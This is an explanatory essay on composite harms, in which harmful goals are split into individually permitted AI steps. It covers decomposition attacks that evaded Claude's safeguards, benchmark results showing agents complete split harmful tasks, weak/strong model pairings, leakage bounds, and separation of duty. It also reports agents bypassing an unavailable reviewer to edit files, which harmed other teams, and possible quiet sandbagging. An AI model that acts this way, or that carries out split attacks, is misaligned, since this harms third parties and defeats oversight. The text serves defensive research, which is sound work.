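# Stopping harmful composites built from individually permitted AI actions

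## What a composite harm is

A composite harm is a harmful result of several steps, each of which an overseer would allow if they saw it alone. The steps may be questions to a chatbot, commands run by a program, or approvals inside a company. Banks and armies have long guarded against such combinations by dividing sensitive work among several people. The problem has resurfaced in AI safety because AI systems now carry out long chains of actions, while the usual safeguard checks each action separately.

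A well-documented example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did most of the work. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can act on files, accounts and services. At each turn it reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is an instruction to an outside program, for example to scan a network or send an email. The program's output is added to the conversation, and the loop repeats.

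The attackers wrote software that broke each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and handed these to separate instances of Claude as routine requests. Anthropic wrote that each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software tracked the whole attack and carried results between sessions, so no instance needed information about the jobs' purpose. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the serious escalations, perhaps four to six decisions per campaign by Anthropic's estimate.

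Besides splitting up the work, the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, which limits what the case proves about splitting. A network scan is ordinary work for a hired tester but an attack from anyone else, so the cover story made some of the jobs look innocent, and Anthropic does not estimate how far splitting would have gone without it. The campaign's sustained activity, which no single job would have shown, eventually exposed it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the same method had spread by September 2026 to every class of cyber attacker that the company investigated.

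### The definition

Write h for a harmful goal and q₁, …, qₖ for the steps. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give the core condition for the deliberate case, in which a user splits h into smaller requests. The steps together accomplish h, and no single step does:

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k,

where ⊨ stands for "accomplishes". The usual name for this kind of splitting is decomposition.

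The formula alone is too broad. A request for a fake bank email does not itself empty anyone's account, so it satisfies qᵢ ⊭ h, but a careful overseer would still refuse it and stop the scheme. A composite harm, as defined here, therefore also requires that each step pass when an overseer judges it alone. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) makes this a separate requirement for the 253 test tasks in its benchmark, DecompBench. Each task must be harmful as a whole and need several dependent steps, none of which may be a harmful instruction in isolation. The whole task must also be too hard for a weak model without safeguards, since an attacker who could use such a model would have no reason to split the task.

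Whether a step passes depends on how much of it the overseer sees. In an example from Kothamasu and colleagues, inserting rows into a database table is neutral, but a safety filter readily refuses an instruction to insert a backdated row into an audit log. Their splitting program therefore writes the incriminating value to a file in one step and has a later step use "the value in the file". An overseer would object to the later step only after opening the file. So the same chain of steps can be a composite harm under one system of oversight and a plain violation under another.

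Two other kinds of attack resemble a composite harm. In a single disguised request, one message contains the whole harmful goal under a false description, such as a scene in a novel. An accurate description of that message would reveal the harm, whereas a true and complete description of each step in a composite may still describe ordinary work. In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction comes from outside the conversation between user and agent. The agent reads it through a tool, in an email or a web page for example, and obeys it as though the user had written it. Pramod and colleagues separate decomposition from injection by who delivers the harm, which is the user in the first and a third party in the second. Attackers can also mix methods, as the espionage group did when it combined decomposition with disguise.

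### Where the steps lie

Composites differ in where their steps lie, and this largely settles who holds a record of all of them.

In the simplest arrangement, every step happens in one session. Pramod and colleagues used decompositions of this kind in their tests, with three to thirteen requests each and a median of seven. The full transcript contains all the evidence, although an attacker can hide it among other requests. In a harder version of the test, they inserted unrelated, harmless requests into about half of the gaps between steps.

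A user can also spread the steps over several sessions. Anthropic describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles and divided the work so that no single session revealed the full intent. One instance of Claude wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests, and the guided rocket that the cell test-fired seems to have failed. In another case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lookups. Anthropic calls these requests "individually mundane", but together they served to route goods to Russia through third countries. This was not a pure composite either, because the same user had Claude write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way round European trade controls.

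Steps taken from several accounts are harder to connect because each account's history may look normal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. A typical prompt is a request for an expert data analyst who explains the reasoning behind each conclusion. Its purpose becomes clear when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. How much this harms anyone besides Anthropic is debatable. The company argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

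The accounts may also be with different providers, in which case no provider has the whole record. Anthropic found a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas passed for people. Claude held the conversations, a small model from another developer suggested replies for hired workers to send, and an image model made the profile pictures. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls such combinations of individually safe systems "heterogeneous attacks" and cites a 2024 experiment in which two models together produced vulnerable code far more often than either did alone.

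In the remaining arrangement, several agents inside one organisation carry out different steps. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) gives a very small example. One agent contributes the digits 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234 and proposes to send it to whoever asked. A check that looks for the complete code lets each half through.

### Composites nobody intended

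No agent in the access-code example needs to intend harm, and inside organisations that may well be the normal case. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts with a customer who deals with several service agents of the same company. Each agent grants a credit within its own approval limit, but together the credits exceed the company's cap on compensation. The customer gets served and every log entry is in order. Ma and colleagues count such a breach as an interaction failure only if the record shows where the agents' work interacted and how that interaction contributed to the breach. This excludes the ordinary case of one agent breaking one rule.

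Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, measured something close to a composite harm. Alice and Bob are agents with separate tasks in a shared code repository. Alice needs a change to a file that Bob owns, and the proper route is to ask a reviewer, who approves only changes that hurt nobody else. The researchers then made the reviewer unavailable. Bob has permission to edit the file, so Bob can do Alice the favour of making the change without review and without breaking any access rule. Nobody told the agents to help each other, and they shared no reward. Across four models, such favours occurred in 58.8 percent of runs on the researchers' own benchmark and in 95 percent on a second one built from realistic repositories. On tasks where a harmful change and a safe one would both have worked, 43.7 percent of the completed favours damaged the work of a team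 that was not present. Because the researchers deliberately blocked the proper route, these rates are weak evidence of how often agents bypass a reviewer who answers promptly.

Sometimes the organisation's own rules, taken together, permit the harm. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) models a computing facility in which the government has lawfully stopped a program. A scheduling agent may classify programs as critical and create standby copies of them, and a continuity agent may restart critical programs that have a standby copy. The stop order covers only the copies that existed when the government issued it, so the scheduling agent can classify the stopped program as critical and make a new copy, which the continuity agent can then start. No single agent in the model can cause this, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of its five agents can. Sahoo and Shenk did the analysis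 by hand on an architecture they designed themselves, so it shows that such a gap in the rules can exist, but not how common it is.

In the most awkward variant, no single run contains anything wrong. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, imagine a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the same slots are free in two different weeks, but the assistant offers different ones because one week's busy block is a confidential job interview. Each offer names a slot that really is free. The leak is in the difference between the two offers, so it can be found only by comparing the runs. Pandey and colleagues prove that a checker that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm catches no leaks of this type. The "steps" of a composite can therefore be whole, compliant runs.

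### A purchase in four steps

The standard illustration of the problem is much older than language models. David Clark and David Wilson used it in a 1987 paper on commercial computer security, and Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, take it up again. A company buys goods in four steps:

1. Someone orders the goods and records the details of the order.
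2. Someone records the arrival of the invoice and checks that it matches the order.
3. Someone confirms that the goods have arrived and match the invoice.
4. Someone authorises payment to the supplier.

Each of these actions is routine office work, but a clerk who does all four can use them to steal. The clerk orders printers from a shell company they own, enters its invoice, confirms delivery of printers that never existed, and authorises the payment. An auditor will find that the order, invoice and receipt agree, because the same person wrote all three. Clark and Wilson's point was that a computer can check whether records agree with each other, but has to rely on people to check whether they match what is actually in the warehouse. If a different person confirms deliveries, the clerk can't get a false receipt unless that person lies too.

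The same argument applies if an AI agent with access to the company's ordering, invoicing, stock and payment software replaces the clerk. In computer security, a principal is a person or AI agent to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. A permission is the right to perform some operation, such as authorising payments. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "purchasing clerk", that an organisation assigns to principals instead of granting each permission separately.

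The company might also add a monitor, a second system that reads what the principals do and flags what looks harmful. Monitors miss some harmful cases and flag some harmless ones. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. At a rate of 10 percent, a company with 1,000 honest purchases a month has 100 false alarms to investigate. Researchers therefore usually set a tolerable false-positive rate and measure how much harm the monitor catches within it. AUC measures how well a monitor separates harmful cases from harmless ones before anyone chooses a threshold for flagging. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. One monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested was very good at detecting decompositions, with an AUC of 0.96, but barely better than guessing on prompt injections,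 with an AUC of 0.52.

### What an overseer can vary

The company can stop the clerk in several ways. For example, it can decide in advance who may act, and never give the same principal permission both to order and to pay. This rule is simple to check but rigid, and a small office may not have enough staff to follow it.

It can instead use the record of each purchase to determine what each clerk may do next. Any clerk may then do any of the four steps, but whoever placed an order can no longer authorise payment for it. The software has to keep a reliable history of each purchase and check it before every step.

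A third choice is who reads the record and how much of it they see. A reviewer who sees one entry at a time will approve all four. A reviewer who sees the whole purchase may notice that the same name appears on every entry, and one who can compare purchases may notice that the supplier has only ever dealt with one clerk. If the steps are spread across different accounts or providers, someone must first combine the records.

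The company can also decide who must agree before the money is paid. *AuthorityLens* (2026) calls a set of principals sufficient for an outcome if the system's rules let them bring it about without anyone else's help. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient coalition if it stops being sufficient when any member leaves. In the careless office, the clerk alone is such a coalition for the outcome "the supplier receives money". Separating duties is meant to make every minimal sufficient coalition for that outcome larger.

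Dividing the four permissions among four agents does not achieve this by itself. Sahoo and Shenk observe that if the rules depend only on the state of the records and not on who produced them, a group of agents can bring about exactly what one agent with all their permissions could. The payment agent pays whenever it finds a matching order, invoice and receipt, wherever they came from. A rule that the payer must not be the principal who placed the order depends on who acts, and it raises the number of principals required for the fraud from one to two.

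## What gets through when each step is judged alone

Most safeguards on AI models judge each step alone, like the reviewer who sees one entry of the purchase at a time. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and many add a guard model, a smaller model that labels each message safe or unsafe. Some researchers have measured how much harm gets past these checks when an attacker splits a harmful task into steps, and others have tried to prove a minimum amount that must get past.

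### Whole tasks and split tasks

For agents, the main measurement comes from DecompBench, a benchmark by Kothamasu and colleagues whose requirements helped define composite harm above. Its 253 tasks cover eight categories of harm, including data theft, social engineering and harassment, but nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. Each task takes place in a simulated company with its own database, code repository, file storage and chat.

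Seven agents attempted every task both as a single request and as a sequence of three to nine steps, six on average. In the sequences, the researchers cleared the conversation history after each step, so the agent could learn about earlier steps only from the changes those steps had left in the company's systems. The researchers counted a task as a full success if every check for the harmful result passed afterwards, and as refused if the agent declined the whole task or any of its steps.

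| Agent | Refused, whole (%) | Refused, split (%) | Full success, whole (%) | Full success, split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

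Six of the agents refused at least 88.3 percent of the whole tasks but at most 16.6 percent of the split ones. They fully succeeded at no more than 2.8 percent of the whole tasks, compared with between 42.7 and 68.3 percent of the split ones. The exception was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model that anyone can download, which refused few tasks in either form.

Only the part of that rise that comes from getting round refusals is a failure of oversight. Splitting also helps an attacker by making the work easier. GPT-5-mini attempted about 30 of the whole tasks in each run and completed none. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed about 21 percent of the whole tasks that it did not refuse, and about 33 percent of the split ones.

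Kothamasu and colleagues also showed all 1,522 steps, one at a time, to three guard models that had played no part in writing them. The guards labelled about 97 percent of the steps benign, and a person who checked a sample of 150 mostly agreed. This confirms that the steps look harmless on their own, as the researchers intended, but it doesn't estimate how innocent a real attacker's steps would look. If the same guards also flag about 3 percent of ordinary office work, their flags don't help distinguish these steps from ordinary ones.

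### Why the other split tasks failed

Between a third and two thirds of the split tasks still fell short of full success, but refusals explain only 2.8 to 32.1 percent of these failures, depending on the agent. In the rest, the agent attempted the task and made a mistake, such as sending a malformed command to a database, misreading a value from an earlier step, or forging records that duplicated existing ID numbers. When GPT-5-mini failed this way, its first mistake came in the last third of the steps 57 percent of the time, after much of the work was complete. For the six agents that refused most whole tasks, between 61.9 and 87.4 percent of all the checks for harm passed in the split form.

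The most capable models did worse in this test. Claude Opus 5 completed 25 percentage points fewer split tasks than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and its extra refusals can explain at most 8 of those points. After reading the transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues blame overthinking. But they count every failure without an explicit refusal as a failure of skill, so their classification can't rule out that some agents grew suspicious and quietly did a poor job.

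As a control, the researchers also tested the small model Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. Given the whole tasks, it refused none of the 253 and completed none. So an attacker can't hand these tasks to just any willing model, and the capable, guarded agents were providing help that this one could not. The control is weak evidence about attackers with more capable models, since Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 15.7 percent of the tasks whole. The control model also did not attempt the split versions, which might have been easy enough for it.

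### What the strong model adds

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, put a number on this kind of help. They assume an attacker with two models: a strong one that refuses harmful requests, and a weak one that complies but lacks the knowledge. For a set of harmful tasks T, the misuse uplift is

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. As in DecompBench, the tasks must be too hard for the weak model alone. The strong model must also refuse them, or the benchmark can't test safeguards. Few questions meet both conditions. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, along with some on cybersecurity.

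OpenAI's GPT-5 refused nearly all of the biology questions when asked directly, so it answered only 1.3 percent correctly. When the attacker split each question and the weak model combined the replies, the rate rose to 45.3 percent with an existing splitting method and 50.6 percent with an improved one. The best method of disguising the whole question reached 18.7 percent. Splitting did not have this advantage over disguise on models that refused less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, answered 64.7 percent of the questions correctly when asked directly, and disguise raised that figure more than splitting did.

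The jump from 1.3 percent to about 50 overstates the uplift, because refusals count as wrong answers and put GPT-5's direct score far below what blind guessing would earn. The weak model alone scored close to guessing, which is 25 percent if a question has four options. By the paper's definition, the uplift from GPT-5 is therefore probably nearer 20 or 25 points than 45 or 50. That is still a lot of help from a model that refuses almost every direct question. But 50 questions are a small sample, and choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out laboratory work. The models are also getting old, and GPT-5, which refused the most, is older than the GPT-5.6 Sol in DecompBench.

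A further test suggests that splitting helped by getting round refusals. On biology questions that the strong model did not refuse, splitting gave worse results than asking directly. If splitting helped only because the models spent longer reasoning, it should have helped on these questions too.

Brown and colleagues then showed a guard model, Llama Guard 3, one prompt at a time and asked it to distinguish pieces of refused questions from pieces of questions that frontier models normally answer. Its AUC was 0.60, not much better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. Training it on examples of this attack raised the AUC to 0.76. The test is hard because both sets of pieces come from questions about dangerous biology, but a provider that wants to keep serving biologists faces much the same problem. Judging a user's most suspicious questions together worked better, as a later section describes.

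*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024; ICML 2025) introduced the idea of pairing a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that complies. In its experiment, which is the source of the "heterogeneous attacks" mentioned earlier, the attacker wanted working programs with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus could write good programs but refused to add the hole, while Llama 2 70B complied but usually wrote programs that did not work. Alone, neither succeeded in more than about 3 percent of 300 cases. Together they succeeded in 43 percent, because the strong model did the difficult, harmless part and the weak model did the easy, harmful part. Splitting the job but giving both parts to the same model barely improved either model's results.

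That pair showed the largest gain of those that Jones and colleagues tried. Another weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded 25 percent of the time alone and 31 percent with the same partner. GPT-4 graded the answers, and another model had written the problems. Whatever the exact figures, testing models one at a time would have passed Claude 3 Opus as safe, and in a narrow sense correctly, since it never produced anything harmful. This attack is not a composite harm as defined here, because its last step is openly harmful. That step gets through only because the attacker runs the weak model privately, where no overseer sees it. The attack still limits what the strong model's provider can achieve, since even a complete record of that model's work contains no harmful step.

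### How much the answers give away

A filter asks whether an answer is acceptable in itself. To someone who combines answers, what matters is how much closer each one brings them to the thing they want to know. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, turned this into a quantity. Suppose the attacker has a dangerous question with one correct answer. Let p be the attacker's confidence in that answer at the start, and p′ the confidence after reading some replies from the model. The leakage is

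p′ · log(p′ / p).

The logarithm measures how much the confidence has grown, and the factor p′ gives more weight to growth that ends near certainty. Confidence grows ninefold whether it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.001 to 0.009, but with natural logarithms the leakage is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Confidence can grow this way even if none of the replies contains anything objectionable.

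To be safe against such an attacker, a provider has to keep the expected leakage below some limit, whatever the attacker already knows and whichever questions they choose. Checking every possible set of questions is hopeless. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a theorem that starts from single replies. If the expected leakage of any one reply is at most ε, then for k replies

total leakage ≤ kε + (terms for the dependence between replies).

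The dependence terms are zero under certain conditions, for example when a fixed rule derives every reply from one true answer. The provider can then divide the total leak it will allow by the number of questions. To keep the total from exceeding 1 over 100 questions, it can let each reply leak at most 0.01. So a safeguard that checks one reply at a time can in principle control the total, provided that it limits how much each reply leaks instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, and that something limits the number of questions. An attacker can get around the limit on questions by repeatedly opening new accounts.

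The dependence terms can be very large. Suppose one reply is a random four-digit number and another is the last four digits of the sum of that number and a secret code. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the code, but subtracting the first from the second reveals all of it. Even without such dependence, the theorem limits only an average over possible secrets, not each case. Suppose again that two agents each supply half of the access code 1234. Learning the first two digits improves someone's chance of guessing the code from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and by the formula this leaks only 0.05. The last two digits alone also leak 0.05, but both halves together leak 9.2.

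A limit on leakage also makes the model less useful. The simplest way to enforce one is to return the real reply with probability

t = ε / (the most that one reply could leak)

and an empty reply otherwise. If a reply could leak 1 and the limit is 0.01, users get an answer to one question in a hundred. Cleverer methods would waste less, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a ceiling for all of them. What an honest user can learn is at most ε, plus an amount that depends on how far the user's question differs from the dangerous one and on what the reply says about harmless answers. Someone who asks about baking bread need lose nothing. A vaccine researcher, who wants to know much the same things as a person building a weapon, may learn little more than ε.

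The theorem gives no way to measure leakage in practice. In the paper's experiments, the dangerous question and its correct answer are known in advance, but a provider would have to estimate leakage for dangers nobody has listed and attackers whose knowledge it can only guess. A limit on each reply also mostly slows attackers rather than stopping them. According to *Bits Leaked per Query*, an attacker who wants an error rate of δ needs at least log(1/δ)/I questions, where I is the information each reply gives away, so halving the leak doubles the minimum number of questions.

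### Can a filter on single steps be enough?

A filter that sees only the current step must treat identical steps the same way, whoever sends them. If honest users and attackers both need the step, the filter either lets the attackers through or turns the honest users away. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument for language models in *LLM Censorship*, pointing out that users can assemble a forbidden text from permitted pieces requested in separate conversations.

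*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, may reach it together. In the smallest example, each agent has one capability, and having both unlocks a third, forbidden one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that even a single agent is extremely hard to certify. With limits on memory and running time, whether it is safe can always be determined, but a checker that can only observe the agent's choices may have to try every possible context. If a context is a list of 100 entries with two possible values each, there are more than 10³⁰ contexts. Both results concern the worst case, so they rule out a general guarantee but don't show how often a filter would catch the composites that people actually attempt.

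So a filter on single steps can sometimes suffice. A limit on leakage is one example, with the drawback just described. Glukhov and colleagues describe another in *LLM Censorship*, in which a provider restricts inputs or outputs to a list it has approved in advance. That would ruin a general chatbot, but it may suit an agent that only needs to issue invoices.

Some evidence supports the more practical objection that many harmful plans contain a step that gives them away. In the later version of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues report that some purely factual questions probably can't be split usefully. Their splitting program ended up asking the dangerous question itself, which a filter can recognise. Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of their agents on split tasks from MT-AgentRisk, an older benchmark whose tasks weren't designed to be split. The agents refused 7.4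 to 24.4 percent of those, against 1.8 to 6.2 percent in DecompBench. Since DecompBench selects tasks without a telltale step, its low refusal rates probably understate what filters catch elsewhere. Even so, the agents fully completed 44.7 to 50.7 percent of the split tasks from the older benchmark.

Checking every step gives a filter more chances to catch an attack, but this helps only if harmful steps look different from ordinary ones. A filter that flags each step of an attack independently with a probability of 3 percent will flag at least one step in about 17 percent of six-step attacks. If it also flags 3 percent of ordinary steps, it will interrupt about 17 percent of legitimate six-step jobs too.

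The outcome also depends on whether the attacker needs the blocked step. In DecompBench, no task with a refused step ended in full success, although the attacker followed a fixed plan and could not reword the step. Attackers who seek knowledge can tolerate more refusals. In the test by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 answered only 48.3 percent of the partial questions, but the attacker still got about half of the final answers right. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split 600 harmful goals into five questions each. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8 percent of the questions outright and another 19.2 percent in part, but the partial refusals often contained fragments that were useful once combined. Of the eight models tested, DeepSeek-Chat refused the most questions outright, 11.1 percent, and the AI judges found its combined answers comparatively less helpful for the harmful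 goal.

Filters on single steps are therefore worth having against a plan that needs a step honest people rarely take, but the purchase fraud has no such step.

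## Static separation of duty: dividing permissions in advance

A company can still prevent the purchase fraud through static separation of duty, which means dividing permissions so that no clerk can take all four steps. The company sets these permissions before any work starts, so nobody has to judge the steps as they happen.

### From two keys to four steps

Before computers, people sometimes called this practice the "two-man rule". In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder call it "separation of privilege" and list it among eight principles for designing secure systems. They argue that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because its owner can give the keys to different people, organisations or programs, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit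 box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. They credit the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the principle applies to computers.

In both examples, two people consent to the same act. In Clark and Wilson's 1987 purchasing example, up to four people do four different jobs, and nobody has to approve the whole purchase. The person who confirms a delivery vouches only for that delivery. The arrangement therefore fails if the warehouse clerk, even an honest one, signs the paperwork without checking the delivery.

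Clark and Wilson paired separation of duty with "well-formed transactions", which let staff change records only in ways that keep the records consistent with each other. They described the two together as "at the heart of fraud and error control". According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, researchers met for three days that October in response to their paper to work towards a model of what keeps information trustworthy.

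### The policy

Li and colleagues turned the idea into an exact condition. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the permissions that a sensitive task needs, and let k be the smallest number of principals who should be able to complete it, where k is at least 2 and at most n. Write perms(u) for the set of permissions that principal u holds. The system satisfies the policy if, for every choice of k−1 principals u₁, …, uₖ₋₁,

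perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) does not contain all of p₁, …, pₙ.

In words, no k−1 principals together hold all n permissions. If holding those permissions is the only way to complete the task, then every minimal sufficient coalition for the task has at least k members.

The purchase involves four permissions: ordering, recording the invoice, confirming receipt and authorising payment. With k = 4, each would need a different holder. Li and colleagues think this may be too restrictive, since a company may be willing to let the person who places an order also record the invoice. They set k = 3 for the four permissions and add a second policy, with k = 2, for ordering and paying. Without the second policy, one clerk could both order and pay if two other people each held one of the remaining permissions.

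The policy covers what people could do, whether or not they ever do it. A clerk who is allowed to both order and pay breaks the second policy even if they have never paid for their own order. A company in which nobody may authorise payments cannot buy anything, but it satisfies both policies.

### Mutual exclusion of roles

The usual way to separate duties is mutual exclusion of roles. In its general form, no principal may hold t or more of m named roles. Most often t and m are both 2, so no principal may hold both roles in a pair.

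Li and colleagues distinguish the policy, which is the objective, from the exclusions, which are one mechanism for achieving it. An exclusion limits the roles of one person at a time, while the policy limits the permissions of a group. In the American standard for role-based systems, "static separation of duty" refers to the exclusions themselves, which makes it easy to forget to check whether they achieve the objective.

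Suppose the company has three roles. Purchasing may order goods and record invoices, Warehouse may confirm receipt, and Accounts may authorise payment. The policy is k = 3 for all four permissions.

| What Purchasing may do | Roles that exclude each other | Fewest people who can hold all four permissions |
|---|---|---|
| order, invoice | none | 1 |
| order, invoice | Purchasing and Accounts | 2 |
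| order, invoice | every pair | 3 |
| order, invoice, payment | every pair | 2 |

Barring anyone from holding both Purchasing and Accounts keeps the person who orders from paying, but one clerk can still hold both Purchasing and Warehouse. That clerk can order the imaginary printers, record the invoice and confirm the delivery. An honest colleague in Accounts then finds three matching records and pays. Two people took part, but only one was dishonest. The number k counts everyone a task needs, including any who don't know what they are helping with.

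If every pair of roles is exclusive, each person holds at most one role. The purchase requires all three roles, so it takes three people, and the dishonest purchaser now needs a false receipt from someone else.

Now suppose a manager wants small bills paid faster and adds the payment permission to Purchasing. Everyone still holds only one role, so a check of the exclusions still passes. But the policy has failed, because a purchaser and a warehouse clerk now hold all four permissions between them, and the purchaser alone can order and pay.

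Adding more exclusions cannot fix this, because two people with one role each already hold all the permissions between them, and an exclusion has no effect on someone with a single role. The company has to change which permissions the roles contain. Li and colleagues prove more generally that exclusions cannot enforce a policy if some k−1 roles together contain all the permissions (apart from a complication with roles that inherit from other roles).

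A user can also gain a conflicting permission through a role that nobody thought to exclude. Kuhn's *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* gives an abstract example of this. In a company, for instance, the Purchasing role might exclude Accounts, but the company later creates a Holiday Cover role that also includes the payment permission. A purchaser who takes on Holiday Cover can then pay for orders without holding Accounts.

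Kuhn's remedy is "complete exclusion", under which a permission in a mutually exclusive role may not appear in any other role. This would have blocked both Holiday Cover and the manager's change to Purchasing. Kuhn proves that enforcing complete exclusion when people receive their roles is sufficient to stop any one person from completing a task whose permissions the company has divided among exclusive roles. The weaker condition that each of two exclusive roles has some permission the other lacks is necessary but not sufficient. Once any two roles exclude each other, the system also can't have a "root" role that includes all the others, which many computer systems have for their administrators.

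Some systems let a person hold two exclusive roles as long as they don't use both in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that this does not separate duties, because a clerk can log in as a purchaser, place the order, then log back in under Accounts and pay for it. Attackers who spread a harmful task over several chatbot sessions exploit the same gap. The restriction does limit how much damage an accident in one session can do, which Li and colleagues take to be its real purpose. Kuhn, however, suggests it for organisations too small to divide permissions strictly, if auditors check the records afterwards.

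### How hard it is to check

A company with 1,000 employees and k = 3 has to make sure that no two of them together hold all the permissions for the task. There are 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check in a moment. But for a longer task with k = 6, it would have to check about 8 trillion groups of five.

Li and colleagues prove that checking the policy directly is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that a violation is easy to demonstrate by naming k−1 people who together hold all the permissions, but every known method of confirming that no such group exists takes exponential time in the worst case. This hardly matters for the purchase, because the straightforward method becomes slow only as k grows, and k can't exceed the number of permissions, which is four.

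Checking exclusions is fast no matter how many there are. The system counts each person's roles and compares the count with the limit. When someone receives a new role, the system has to recheck only that person.

The company still needs to check whether its exclusions enforce the policy, which is again coNP-complete, even in the simplest case, where every exclusion concerns two roles and the policy only forbids one person from holding all n permissions. The difficulty comes from permissions that appear in more than one role. If an employee tries to collect 30 permissions, each available from three roles, there are about 200 trillion ways to choose the roles, and choosing one role may rule out others through the exclusions. To be sure the policy holds, the company has to know that every one of these combinations breaks an exclusion.

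In practice a computer can often settle the matter without trying them all. Li and colleagues show how to translate it into SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. For the purchase with k = 3, the variables describe which roles two imaginary employees hold. After the manager's change, the conditions are:

- at least one of the two has Purchasing, which is the only source of the order and invoice permissions;
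- at least one has Warehouse;
- at least one has Purchasing or Accounts, either of which allows payment;
- neither has two roles.

A SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be met, will find that one employee can have Purchasing and the other Warehouse. Any solution is an assignment of roles that obeys the exclusions but breaks the policy, so it shows the company which roles cause the violation. If the solver proves there is no solution, the exclusions enforce the policy.

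SAT is also very hard in the worst case, but the worst cases are unusually tangled. When a good solver finds that a few choices contradict each other, it discards every combination that includes them, which can eliminate billions at once. The size of the problem also depends on the number of roles, not the number of employees. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users but only 1,300 roles. The company has to repeat the check only when it changes what the roles contain or how they inherit from each other, which happens less often than hiring. Li and colleagues therefore argue that the complexity results are no reason to give up exclusions. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test the method on a real company's roles.

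A designer can also derive the exclusions from the policy, so that they need no separate verification, but the derived exclusions are often stricter than the policy. For example, if each of the four steps has its own role and k = 3, one exclusion produced by Li and colleagues' procedure forbids anyone from holding more than one of the ordering, invoice and receipt roles. This is sufficient, because those three roles then need three people. But it also forbids an office in which one clerk orders and records invoices, a second confirms deliveries and a third pays, even though this arrangement meets the policy. The procedure also produces exclusions that would allow this arrangement, but each of them forbids some other harmless one. Li and colleagues prove that exclusions can match the policy exactly only when k is 2 or equals the number of roles. A large company can work around the extra restrictions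 by reassigning people, but an office with three clerks may not be able to.

### When permissions change

The static policy describes a system at one moment, while a purchase may take weeks. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who places an order while he has permission to order goods. The company then replaces that permission with permission to authorise payments, and Bob pays for his earlier order, so one person has completed both steps. A check after each change would have found nothing wrong, because Bob never held both permissions at once.

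To prevent this, the company can clear every unfinished purchase that involves a permission before taking that permission away from anyone, though this is awkward if orders stay open for months. The company can also keep a history of who did what on those purchases, which amounts to using dynamic separation of duty for the cases the static rule misses. The gap is likely to matter more for AI agents than for clerks, because a company can give an agent a new role several times a day, while people change jobs every few years.

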